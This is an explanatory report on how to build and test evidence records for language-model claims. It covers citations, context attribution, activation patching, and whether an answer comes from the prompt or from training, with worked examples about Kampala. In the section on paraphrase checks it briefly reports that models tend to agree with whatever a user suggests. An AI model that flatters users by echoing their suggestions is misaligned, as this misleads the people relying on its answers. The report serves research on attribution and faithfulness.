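# Evidence records for language model claims and how well they match the model's internal computation

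## What an evidence record is and what it must match

An evidence record is an explicit, inspectable statement of what a language model's claim rests on. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The text doesn't show where its content came from, so researchers have developed methods that try to supply that information. A fact-checker can use the record to confirm a claim, and an engineer can use it to find the part of the system that produced a wrong answer.

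If a chatbot writes "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", several kinds of record could accompany the claim. The chatbot may cite an encyclopedia passage that the system looked up. One could also try to identify which training documents influenced the answer, among the probably thousands that state the fact. Another record could be a diagram of the numerical steps inside the model that led from "Uganda" to "Kampala". The chatbot can also write an explanation of how it arrived at the answer, if asked. Any of these records might be accurate while the others are wrong, and all of them can look equally credible.

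Two questions about an evidence record are easy to confuse: whether the source gives good reason to believe the claim, and whether the record describes the computation that produced the claim. This report calls the second property fidelity, though most papers call it faithfulness.

### Programs whose record is their mechanism

This kind of mismatch could not occur in some older AI programs. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, drew its conclusions from if–then rules that its developers had collected from medical experts. One rule was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's certainty scale) that it is *Neisseria*.

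*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is working on, Rule 037, and shows which conditions are already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) and which one is still open. If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule gives evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN explains that Rule 003 uses the family to identify the organism. The command HOW shows how MYCIN established something it already holds as true. It names Rule 027 as the source of the organism's oxygen requirements, and for the staining result it prints "You said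 so" with the number of the question that the physician had answered.

MYCIN could do this because it built a "history tree" during the consultation. Each node held a goal, the rules the program tried for it, whether each rule succeeded, and why any failed. The program moves up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. The explanation cites the same rule that drew the conclusion, so the record almost has to match the computation.

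MYCIN's record still left out the reasons behind its rules, as Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students with them (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but neither fact was anywhere in the program. MYCIN also could not explain why it considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial. It did so because whoever wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order. Clancey found that physicians, too, often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. MYCIN's trace had nearly perfect fidelity, but it did not show whether anyone should believe the rules.

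A second program of that period, the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle published in 1979, used its records to trace the consequences of a change. The system, later renamed a reason maintenance system, stored each belief with a justification, which listed the beliefs it followed from. Suppose such a program stores the beliefs that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and that embassies are in capitals, and has derived from them that the French embassy in Uganda is in Kampala. The justification for this conclusion lists both premises. If someone withdraws the first premise, the program follows the links forward and withdraws the conclusion, along with anything that depended on it. A belief with a second, independent justification, such as an entry in a diplomatic directory, stays. The program doesn't need to check beliefs that have no link to the capital.

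A language model is a neural network, which doesn't store reasons alongside facts. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. Whatever the weights hold about Kampala comes with no list of the documents that taught it or the other facts that depend on it. This gap shows when researchers try to edit facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested methods that change a stored fact by altering the weights, and found that prominent methods often failed to change related facts as well. A survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the example of editing "Paris is the capital of France" and then checking whether the model has also updated "The capital of France is Paris". Doyle's program would have made that update by following a link.

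### What a language model computes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, while the model processes the final word of "The capital of Uganda is", a head can copy in information from the position of "Uganda". The MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. Heads and MLPs both add their output to a running total at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. This helps anyone making an evidence record, because they can sensibly ask what a single component added to the total and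 what would happen without it.

After the last layer the model turns the total into a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the logit of a token *y* is

ℓ(*y*) = *h* · *W*(*y*),

where *h* is the final activation at that position and *W*(*y*) is a list of weights belonging to *y*. The two lists have the same length; one multiplies them entry by entry and sums the products. A standard formula then converts logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits matter to the result: a token whose logit is larger by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

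"Kampala" can therefore come from the weights, which are the same for every user and every question, or from the prompt, which is the text the model receives on this occasion. The prompt includes the question, any instructions and, in many products, passages that a search system has fetched (retrieval-augmented generation). The output does not show which source supplied the word, because a model can write identical text from a document and from memory (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026).

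The activations would help to settle the matter, but they disappear after the run unless somebody saves them. Running the model again is a poor substitute, at least for an outsider. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites measurements in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models that were supposed to be deterministic. Most of the variation occurs because the arithmetic changes slightly with the number of requests a server processes together. Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Where they have not removed it, an audit has to rely on a record made at the time of the run, as MYCIN's did.

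### Support and reliance

A source supports a claim if it gives good reason to believe the claim. A model relied on a source if the model's output depended on that source. Either can be true without the other, so there are four combinations. The table below gives an example of each, where the claim is that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the source is a passage in the prompt.

| | The model relied on the source | The model did not rely on the source |
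|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the claim** | An encyclopedia passage calls Kampala the capital. Change the name to "Entebbe" throughout the passage, and the model answers "Entebbe". | The same passage and the same change, but the model still answers "Kampala". |
| **The source does not support the claim** | A hotel advertisement mentions Kampala nine times and never calls it the capital. Delete it, and the model answers "Entebbe". | A passage describes the fish of Lake Victoria. Delete it, and the answer stays the same. |

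The upper right-hand cell causes most of the problems. A reader who follows the citation finds the claim confirmed, but an engineer who takes the citation as an account of the computation will be misled, because correcting an error in that passage would not correct the answer. This case is common enough to matter. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed values in the passages much as in the table, and found that most of the models they tested attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* reports an earlier finding by Wallat and colleagues that up to 57% of citations in the settings they studied did not reflect reliance on the cited passage.

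The lower left-hand cell gets less attention but may be worse for the user, because the answer depends on something that is not evidence for it. The answer happens to be right in this example, but a different advertisement might have made it wrong.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, trace the confusion to two research communities that used the word "attribution" for different things. Researchers in language processing meant a source that confirms the output, which Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution. Researchers who study training data meant a document that influenced the output, or contributive attribution. Their framework gives both the same form. One fixes a stretch of the output *z*, a collection of possible sources, a scoring function *v* and a cutoff α, and the attributions of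 *z* are all the sources *s* for which

*v*(*z*, *s*) ≥ α.

The two kinds differ in their scoring function. For support, the function can test whether *s* entails *z*, and any competent reader could do the scoring without knowing which model wrote the sentence. For reliance, the function has to involve the model, because it concerns what that model would have written otherwise. The collection of sources may also differ, because a document that was never in the training data can support a claim but cannot have contributed to it through training. Documents that did influence an output are sometimes irrelevant to its content.

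Whether the model cited a source is also a separate question. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) sorts retrieved documents by citation and influence into "used", "hallucinated citation", "uncited influential" and "low influence". The label "hallucinated citation" is poorly chosen, because it covers any cited document whose removal barely changes the answer. That would include the encyclopedia passage in the upper right-hand cell, which exists and says exactly what the answer says.

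A single answer cannot establish reliance, because the output looks the same with or without it. Changing one thing in the prompt and comparing the two answers often settles the question, and the Entebbe test, which works this way, needs no access to the activations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* therefore seems to go too far in concluding that one must look inside the model. Looking inside can also explain how the dependence works, and may reveal dependence that no edit to the prompt would.

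### Fidelity and plausibility

People judge explanations by whether they make sense, so a convincing but inaccurate record can mislead them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper's simplest example of the difference is a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, explains a model's decisions. The component learns to produce the sort of explanation a person would give, but nothing ties its output to how the model made the decision.

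An explanation that doesn't match the model's computation is only a nuisance in some uses, but it is more serious in others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a poor one would at least put the judge on guard.

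They therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure fidelity, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people does not measure fidelity either, as another of their thought experiments shows. Imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each answer. When the answer is right it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong it highlights random punctuation marks. Users will soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and will make better decisions. Every highlight is false as a description of the computation, so the explanation has no fidelity, but it does have utility, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

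In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against the opposite mistake of demanding perfect faithfulness. An explanation is much smaller than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and for some inputs it won't match the computation. Critics can therefore refute almost any method with a well-chosen counterexample, and in 2020 many were doing so. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. They left it to others to build a scale for measuring degrees of faithfulness.

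### Agreement, validity and coverage

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, offer checkable conditions based on the predictions that follow from a record. If the retrieved passage gets most of the credit for "Kampala" in the record, removing the passage should make a large difference. An intervention is a deliberate change of this sort to an input, an activation or a training set.

Agreement means that the effects a record predicts match the effects one observes. Write Δℓ for the change in the logit when one actually makes the intervention, and Δ̂ℓ for the change that the record implies. Agreement requires

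|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance that one has to choose. Suppose the record implies that the logit of "Kampala" will fall by 5 without the passage, and ξ is 0.5. A measured fall of 4.7 passes. A fall of 0.3 does not, and suggests that the answer came mostly from the weights.

The condition rules out evidence from probes alone. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a model's activations. A probe that recovers "Uganda" with perfect accuracy shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention.

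The second condition, validity, is that the test itself puts the model in a state that training prepared it to handle. If replacing "Uganda" with random characters makes the logit of "Kampala" collapse, the model might have relied on the word. The cause might equally be that the prompt has become gibberish, and the model's behaviour on gibberish reveals little about its behaviour on ordinary questions. Madsen and colleagues set a strict standard, requiring that the model trained on the altered states or on an objective that explicitly allowed for them. They trained Steerling-8B to satisfy their conditions, and it saw masked-out tokens throughout training, so masking a token is a fair test of it. Most tests on ordinary models fail this standard, which favours their company, since the company builds models designed to pass. It seems more useful to treat validity as a matter of degree too. Deleting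 a whole passage is a more valid test than zeroing half the model's activations, because it leaves an ordinary prompt.

Coverage is the share of an output that a record accounts for. In Steerling-8B the logit splits exactly into contributions φ from named concepts, plus a remainder ρ that belongs to none of them:

ℓ(*y*) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ.

Suppose the logit of "Kampala" is 16, of which a concept for Uganda contributes 7 and one for capital cities contributes 5. The record then covers 12 of 16, or 75%, and should report the missing 4. Real contributions can be negative and cancel each other out, in which case a simple percentage overstates the record's coverage. Coverage is independent of agreement, so a record may predict the effect of each listed part to two decimal places and still omit most of what produced the answer.

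### Ablation and activation patching

Testing a record of the model's internal steps requires intervening on activations. The oldest such intervention is ablation, which removes a component by overwriting its output with something neutral. Zero ablation writes zeros, and mean ablation writes the component's average output over many texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for inspecting the models that score chatbot answers, describes zero ablation as outside the model's normal range by construction, so zero ablation fails on validity.

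Ablation also removes all the information in an activation at once. While a model processes "The capital of Uganda is", one activation may encode that the text is English, that the question is about a capital, and that the country is Uganda. Ablating it destroys all three, so if the answer changes, researchers cannot tell which of them mattered. Activation patching is more selective because it copies an activation from one run of the model into another whose prompt differs only in the respect under study.

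Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs. For the present claim they would go as follows:

1. The clean run: give the model "The capital of Uganda is" and save its activations.
2. The corrupted run: give it "The capital of Kenya is" and note the output.
3. The patched run: give it the prompt about Kenya again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP at the position of the country's name, with the saved one from the clean run.

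If the third run produces "Kampala", the activation that the experimenter copied was enough to carry the difference between the countries. Usually the result lies somewhere in between, and one needs a number. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the logit of "Kampala" minus that of "Nairobi", which they then normalise:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Here is the calculation with invented figures, treating each city's name as a single token.

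| Run | Logit of "Kampala" | Logit of "Nairobi" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Patched | 14.5 | 11 | 3.5 |

The score is (3.5 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 7.5 / 10 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Patching this single activation therefore recovers three quarters of the difference between the two prompts. A negative score marks a component that pushes towards the wrong answer.

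The experimenter repeats the third run for other components, usually starting with whole stretches of the residual stream and then testing single heads and MLPs. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because an activation in a late layer already reflects what earlier layers computed, so two components in the same chain can each score close to 1.

Activations can also be patched in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it shows which activations are necessary to keep the answer. Their term for patching from clean to corrupted is denoising, which shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Suppose two attention heads both carry the name of the country to the end of the sentence, and either one is enough. Noising one head has no effect because the other still delivers "Uganda", so a careless experimenter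 would conclude that neither head matters. Denoising would identify both heads, since each can restore the answer alone. If the model instead needs two components together, denoising either one alone has no effect, and noising is the way to find them. A record that reports a patching score should therefore include the direction.

The record should also include the pair of prompts, because patching can detect only what differs between them. The prompts about Uganda and Kenya are both about capitals, so the components that detect a question about capitals behave alike in the two runs and score near zero, even if the answer depends heavily on them. To find those components, one would compare the Uganda prompt with one that keeps the country but changes the question, such as "The currency of Uganda is".

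## Finding out whether a claim rests on the prompt or on training

Before anyone traces "Kampala" to a source, they should check that the model gives this answer reliably. Models usually pick each token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often, so a single answer can be a fluke. If "Kampala" has a 60% probability and "Entebbe" 30%, about three runs in ten will name the wrong city. An evidence record for one of those runs would explain an answer that the model doesn't usually give.

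### Does the model hold the claim?

Asking the same question many times reveals lucky answers, but a misleading prompt can still easily change an answer that a model gives consistently. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until simulated colleagues in the prompt agreed on Jacob Palis.

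Questions about neighbouring facts give a better idea of how firm a claim is. For Kampala, one might ask which country the city is in, or where Uganda's parliament meets. Xu and colleagues combine the results into a score:

score = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*),

where *p*₀ is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for *m* neighbouring questions. A model that always gets the capital right, but gets four neighbouring questions right 90%, 80%, 50% and 40% of the time, scores 0.62. Among the claims that Qwen3 had always answered correctly, the top 35% by this score lost 17.6 points of accuracy under pressure from simulated colleagues, and the bottom 35% lost 28.8. The score predicts which claims will hold, but only roughly.

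Paraphrases and negations are further checks that are easy to run. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) count a claim as the model's own only if the model gives the same answer to every rewording of the question and rejects the contradictory answer. They require the rejection because models tend to agree with whatever the user suggests. A model that answers yes to "Is Kampala the capital of Uganda?" may also answer yes to "Is Entebbe the capital?". Asking whether the sentence "Kampala is not the capital of Uganda" is true helps for the same reason.

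Negated sentences can also expose faults in methods that read a model's activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a retest of probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. Accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added. The probes had apparently learned a property that accompanies truth only in affirmative sentences.

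Philosophers require more than stable answers before they call something a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a system can carry information without believing it, and that beliefs are judged by their truth, so a false belief is defective. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The state should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewordings, negations and combinations of a sentence get compatible verdicts. It should be uniform, so that one way of reading it works for cities as well as for arithmetic. The model must also use the state in producing its output, which researchers can test by altering the state and checking whether the answers get worse. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language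 model has such a state.

An evidence record can usually make do with less. It can report how many samples and wordings produced "Kampala", and avoid the word "belief".

### Why Kampala and not Nairobi?

The question "Why did the model write 'Kampala'?" has too many correct answers, such as that the text is in English or that the sentence needs a place name. Asking why the model wrote "Kampala" and not "Nairobi" rules out reasons that favour both cities equally. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) applied this idea to methods that rate input words by how strongly small changes to them would affect the output. They measured the effect on the difference between two scores, the actual token's score minus that of an alternative token, called the foil.

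In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) the same idea appears as a subtraction of logits. The contribution of an input word *s* to the choice is

Δ(Kampala − Nairobi, *s*) = Δ(Kampala, *s*) − Δ(Nairobi, *s*),

where each Δ on the right is the amount that *s* adds to the logit of that city. Suppose that "capital" adds 4 to both logits, while "Uganda" adds 5 to "Kampala" and takes 1 from "Nairobi". Then "capital" contributes nothing to the choice and "Uganda" contributes 6.

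With "Entebbe" as the foil, the result could be reversed, because both cities are in Uganda but only one is the capital. The record should therefore name the foil. For wrong answers, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing the foil. The investigator takes the highest-ranked of the model's ten most likely tokens that would have led to a more correct continuation. If there is none, they check the top ten tokens of a stronger model from the same family, and if that fails too, they choose by hand.

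### Three prompts that locate the source

Once the claim and its foil are fixed, one can find out whether the answer came from a document in the prompt by asking the question three times: without the document, with it, and with a copy that names a different city throughout. The table shows how to interpret the most common results.

| Without the document | With the document | With "Entebbe" in the document | Interpretation |
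|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | Kampala | Kampala | The answer rests on training. |
| Nairobi, or no answer | Kampala | Entebbe | The answer rests on the document. |
| Kampala | Kampala | Entebbe | Training is enough, but the document can override it. |
| Nairobi, or no answer | Kampala | Kampala | The document may have helped the model recall the fact without supplying it. |

In the third row, two reasonable tests of reliance disagree. Deleting the document leaves the answer unchanged, but editing the document changes it. The record should give both results, since an engineer who wants to correct the answer needs the editing result, and a user who wonders whether the model would have given the same answer without the document needs the deletion result.

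The false copy should contradict what the model being tested answers from memory, even if that answer is wrong. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds its prompts this way and labels each answer as coming from the context, from memory or from neither. The third label is useful because a model given a contradiction sometimes produces an answer that matches neither source, such as a third city.

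The run without a document also shows whether the model remembers an answer at all. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that some small models almost never gave the remembered author of a book when the prompt named a different one. But many of these models could not name a single author even when the prompt contained no false statement, so their answers do not show that the prompt overrode memory.

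Removing a document also shortens the prompt, which may itself change the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. The share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B and fell by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B. Replacing the document with an unrelated one of similar length is therefore safer than deleting it.

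A test can also make the model's memory useless instead of contradicting it. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces familiar names with invented ones and keeps the structure of the document, the question and the reasoning the same. If the document is about an invented country with an invented capital, a correct answer must come from the prompt.

### When the prompt contradicts training

Recent models mostly follow the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. When one sentence with a wrong answer preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted that answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the prompt first showed the model its own earlier answer and then presented the false sentence with the words "New source disagrees". Jeripity Venkata attributes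 the drop to competition between the document and the model's memory. But that wording may account for some of the drop, because it signals that something is wrong.

Models adopted false answers less often for well-known facts. In the condition with the model's own answer, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer for 84.6% of questions about the least popular subjects and 53.8% of those about the most popular. Instructions had a larger effect than popularity. The five models almost always followed the document when told to use only the document, but when told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

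Sun and colleagues found that a distracting passage also changed GPT-5.2's answers when they told it to answer from its own knowledge. When the passage agreed with the model's earlier answer, the model chose that answer again 89.2% of the time. This fell to 71.8% when the passage contradicted the answer implausibly, and to 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. An instruction to ignore a document is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored it.

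The wording of the question can reverse the result, so testing a single wording is not enough to establish which source a model relies on. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on 47,299 prompts, each of which stated the wrong capital for a country and then asked for the right one. They compared the log-probabilities of the two cities, so every prompt produced a clear preference. When the prompt posed an ordinary question, Qwen3-14B never preferred the capital it had learned in training. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, it preferred the learned capital in 95% of cases. The prompts were text completions without the usual chat format, so the exact figures may not carry over to chatbots.

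The same experiments show that a prompt's influence can be crude. Stating the false capital twice instead of once made all the Pythia models, an older family of open models, choose it in 85% to 97% of cases. Saying instead that London is *not* the capital of Poland should have removed the statement's influence. This change lowered the largest Pythia model's rate of choosing the false capital by 42 percentage points, but had little effect on the smallest model, which seems to have relied on the city's name regardless of what the sentence said about it.

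A model can follow a false statement without treating it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts in its instructions, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. The model used these facts even in indirectly related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, but often abandoned them when a second model argued against them. After training on thousands of invented documents that presupposed a false fact, the model mostly kept to that fact when challenged, unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

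*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model's output agreed with a false fact in the prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. A method that translates activations into words also produced terms such as "false" and "wrong" while the model processed text that accepted the fact. How readily a claim collapses under challenge is therefore a clue to its source, but a weak one, because the claims that Xu and colleagues tested came from training and many of them collapsed too.

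Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, looked for the part of the computation that decides whether a model follows its prompt or its training. Their prompts presented false claims about colours, such as "grass is purple", either as definite facts or as unverified rumours. Qwen2.5-7B followed the definite version 90% of the time and the rumour 14%. The researchers identified directions in the activations that distinguish the two versions, then swapped the values along them between paired prompts, which is a narrow form of activation patching. The swap closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

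Those percentages add up the effects of swapping both ways, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. The average swap in Qwen achieved about a third of the possible effect. Shih and colleagues also found directions that almost perfectly indicated how confident the wording was, but altering them at any one layer barely changed which source the model followed.

### Scoring the passages one by one

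The three-prompt test treats the document as a whole, but a prompt may contain dozens of passages. Context attribution scores each passage by its effect on the answer. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one passage at a time and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. It needs an extra run for every passage, and it can miss two passages that state the same fact, because deleting one leaves the other in the prompt.

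Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many passages at once instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and keep the model's original answer.
2. Pick a random subset of the sources, giving each an even chance of staying, and delete the rest.
3. Measure the probability *p* that the model would give the original answer to the shortened prompt. The model doesn't have to write a new one.
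4. Convert *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
5. Repeat this with other random subsets, and fit the formula *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … to the results, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if it was not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of source *i*.

LASSO, the fitting procedure, penalises large weights and sets small ones to exactly zero. It suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs.

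In this example with invented figures, the question is again the capital of Uganda. The prompt contains four passages: an encyclopedia entry that names Kampala (A), a travel guide that describes Entebbe as the colonial seat of government (B), a hotel advertisement that mentions Kampala (C) and a text about the fish of Lake Victoria (D).

| Passages kept | Probability of "Kampala" | log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
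|---|---|---|
| none | 73% | 1.0 |
| A, B | 89% | 2.1 |
| A, C | 99.2% | 4.8 |
| A, D | 98.4% | 4.1 |
| B, C | 52% | 0.1 |
| B, D | 29% | −0.9 |
| C, D | 87% | 1.9 |
| A, B, C, D | 96% | 3.1 |

ContextCite would choose the subsets at random. These eight are balanced, with each passage present in four runs, so the fitting can be done by hand. Without a penalty, a passage's weight is the average of the last column over the runs that include it, minus the average over the other runs. For A this is 3.525 − 0.525 = 3.0. The weights of B, C and D are −1.85, 0.9 and 0.05. A penalty that moves each weight up to 0.2 closer to zero leaves 2.8, −1.65, 0.7 and 0.

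The encyclopedia contributed most to the answer, and the travel guide made it less likely. The advertisement also has a positive score, because the scores measure how much the model relied on a passage, not whether the passage supports the answer. The constant *b* is 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% probability of the answer with all four passages removed. The published algorithm returns only the weights, but *b* seems worth keeping because it estimates what the model would do from training alone. Here the answer rests partly on the encyclopedia and partly on training.

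One more run would also test the formula. No run in the table leaves out only the encyclopedia, and for that case the formula gives 1.1 − 1.65 + 0.7 = 0.15, or a probability of 54%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite in much this way. They deleted the highest-scoring sources to see how far the probability of the answer fell, and they checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including leave-one-out. The ranking test is easier to pass than the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, because a method can put the effects in the right order and still get their size wrong. It is also somewhat less valid, because randomly deleting half the sentences of an article leaves a choppier text than most that a model handles.

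### Cheaper methods

Thirty-two extra runs per statement are practical for an audit but not for every answer a chatbot gives. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out by using a small model to discard passages that seem unimportant, so the large model scores only the rest. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search through very long prompts by concentrating on promising parts of the text. Even so, *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM takes hundreds of seconds per answer. Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over all the orders in which the passages could be added, take even more computation to calculate exactly. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds Shapley values more accurate than leave-one-out, but describes leave-one-out as a reasonable choice when computing time is short.

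Using attention weights, the numbers that determine how much information each attention head takes from each earlier token, as a guide would require far less computation because the model calculates them anyway. Averaging them over all the heads works well for some models and badly for others, probably because many heads attend to tokens that have little to do with the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore introduces AT2, a method that learns how much each head should count. AT2 takes 2,000 training examples, makes 32 random deletions in each, and finds the weighting of heads that best predicts the effects. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs, but is done only once per model. After that, scoring the sources of a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as accurate as those from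 a ContextCite-style fit with many deletions. A weighting learned from general examples worked about as well as one learned from the task in question.

AT2 requires access to the model's internals, and ContextCite requires the probability of a given answer, which companies that sell access to a model do not always supply. An outsider who sees only text can still run each of the three prompts many times, in several wordings, and count how often the model answers "Kampala".

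## Checking the citations a model writes

The evidence record that most users see is a citation, usually a bracketed number that follows a sentence and links to a document. The likelihood that the model relied on the cited document depends partly on how the system produced the citation.

### Citing during the answer or afterwards

In generation-time citation, the model writes the citation marker along with the sentence, as it writes any other token. In post-hoc citation, the model writes an answer without citations, then a second step looks for documents that agree with it. This second step has no information about how the model produced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls post-hoc citations unfaithful by design. Such a citation may still happen to name a document the model used.

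Post-hoc citation can still be the better way to find support. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in nearly every method. Its "correctness" score combines precision (the share of the given citations that are right) with recall (the share of the right citations that the method found). Its "coverage" is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer, which differs from the share of an output that a record accounts for. The table gives the results for the most elaborate method of each kind.

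| Dataset | Generation-time: coverage | Generation-time: correctness | Post-hoc: coverage | Post-hoc: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions, short documents) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (questions, long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 77% |

Saxena and colleagues' table clearly shows a trade-off only for FEVER, where post-hoc methods find more of the right citations and generation-time methods make fewer mistakes. They describe the trade-off as consistent, but on ALCE the post-hoc method did better on both measures. The coverage figures are also hard to interpret, because the paper defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words, yet one method scored 95% on coverage and 2% on recall.

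The paper's other main conclusion is that a search system matters more than the timing of the citations. Adding search raised the correctness of generation-time citations on FEVER from 27% to 77%. But on ALCE, a post-hoc method without search reached 88%, far above every method with search, and the paper doesn't explain this result. Two university library staff also judged the answers and found every claim properly supported in 78% of the post-hoc answers and 69% of the others.

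### Testing support

The usual automatic test of a citation is an entailment check, in which a classifier estimates whether the model's sentence follows from the cited passage. If the sentence is "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", an encyclopedia entry that calls Kampala the capital should pass, and a hotel advertisement that only mentions the city should fail.

The check requires a complete claim, but citations often do not supply one. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model attached a citation to the single word "tallest" in a sentence about emperor penguins. When asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma, the model cited documents for "novel" and "the choice" but not for "three months". Such citations can raise the average score even when the answer itself has no source.

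A simpler test is to ask the model for a quotation and search the source for it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applied this test to clinical claims and found that 98.3% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a quotation that matched word for word, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5.4 and 63.2% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. A match shows that the quotation is real, but it may still not support the claim.

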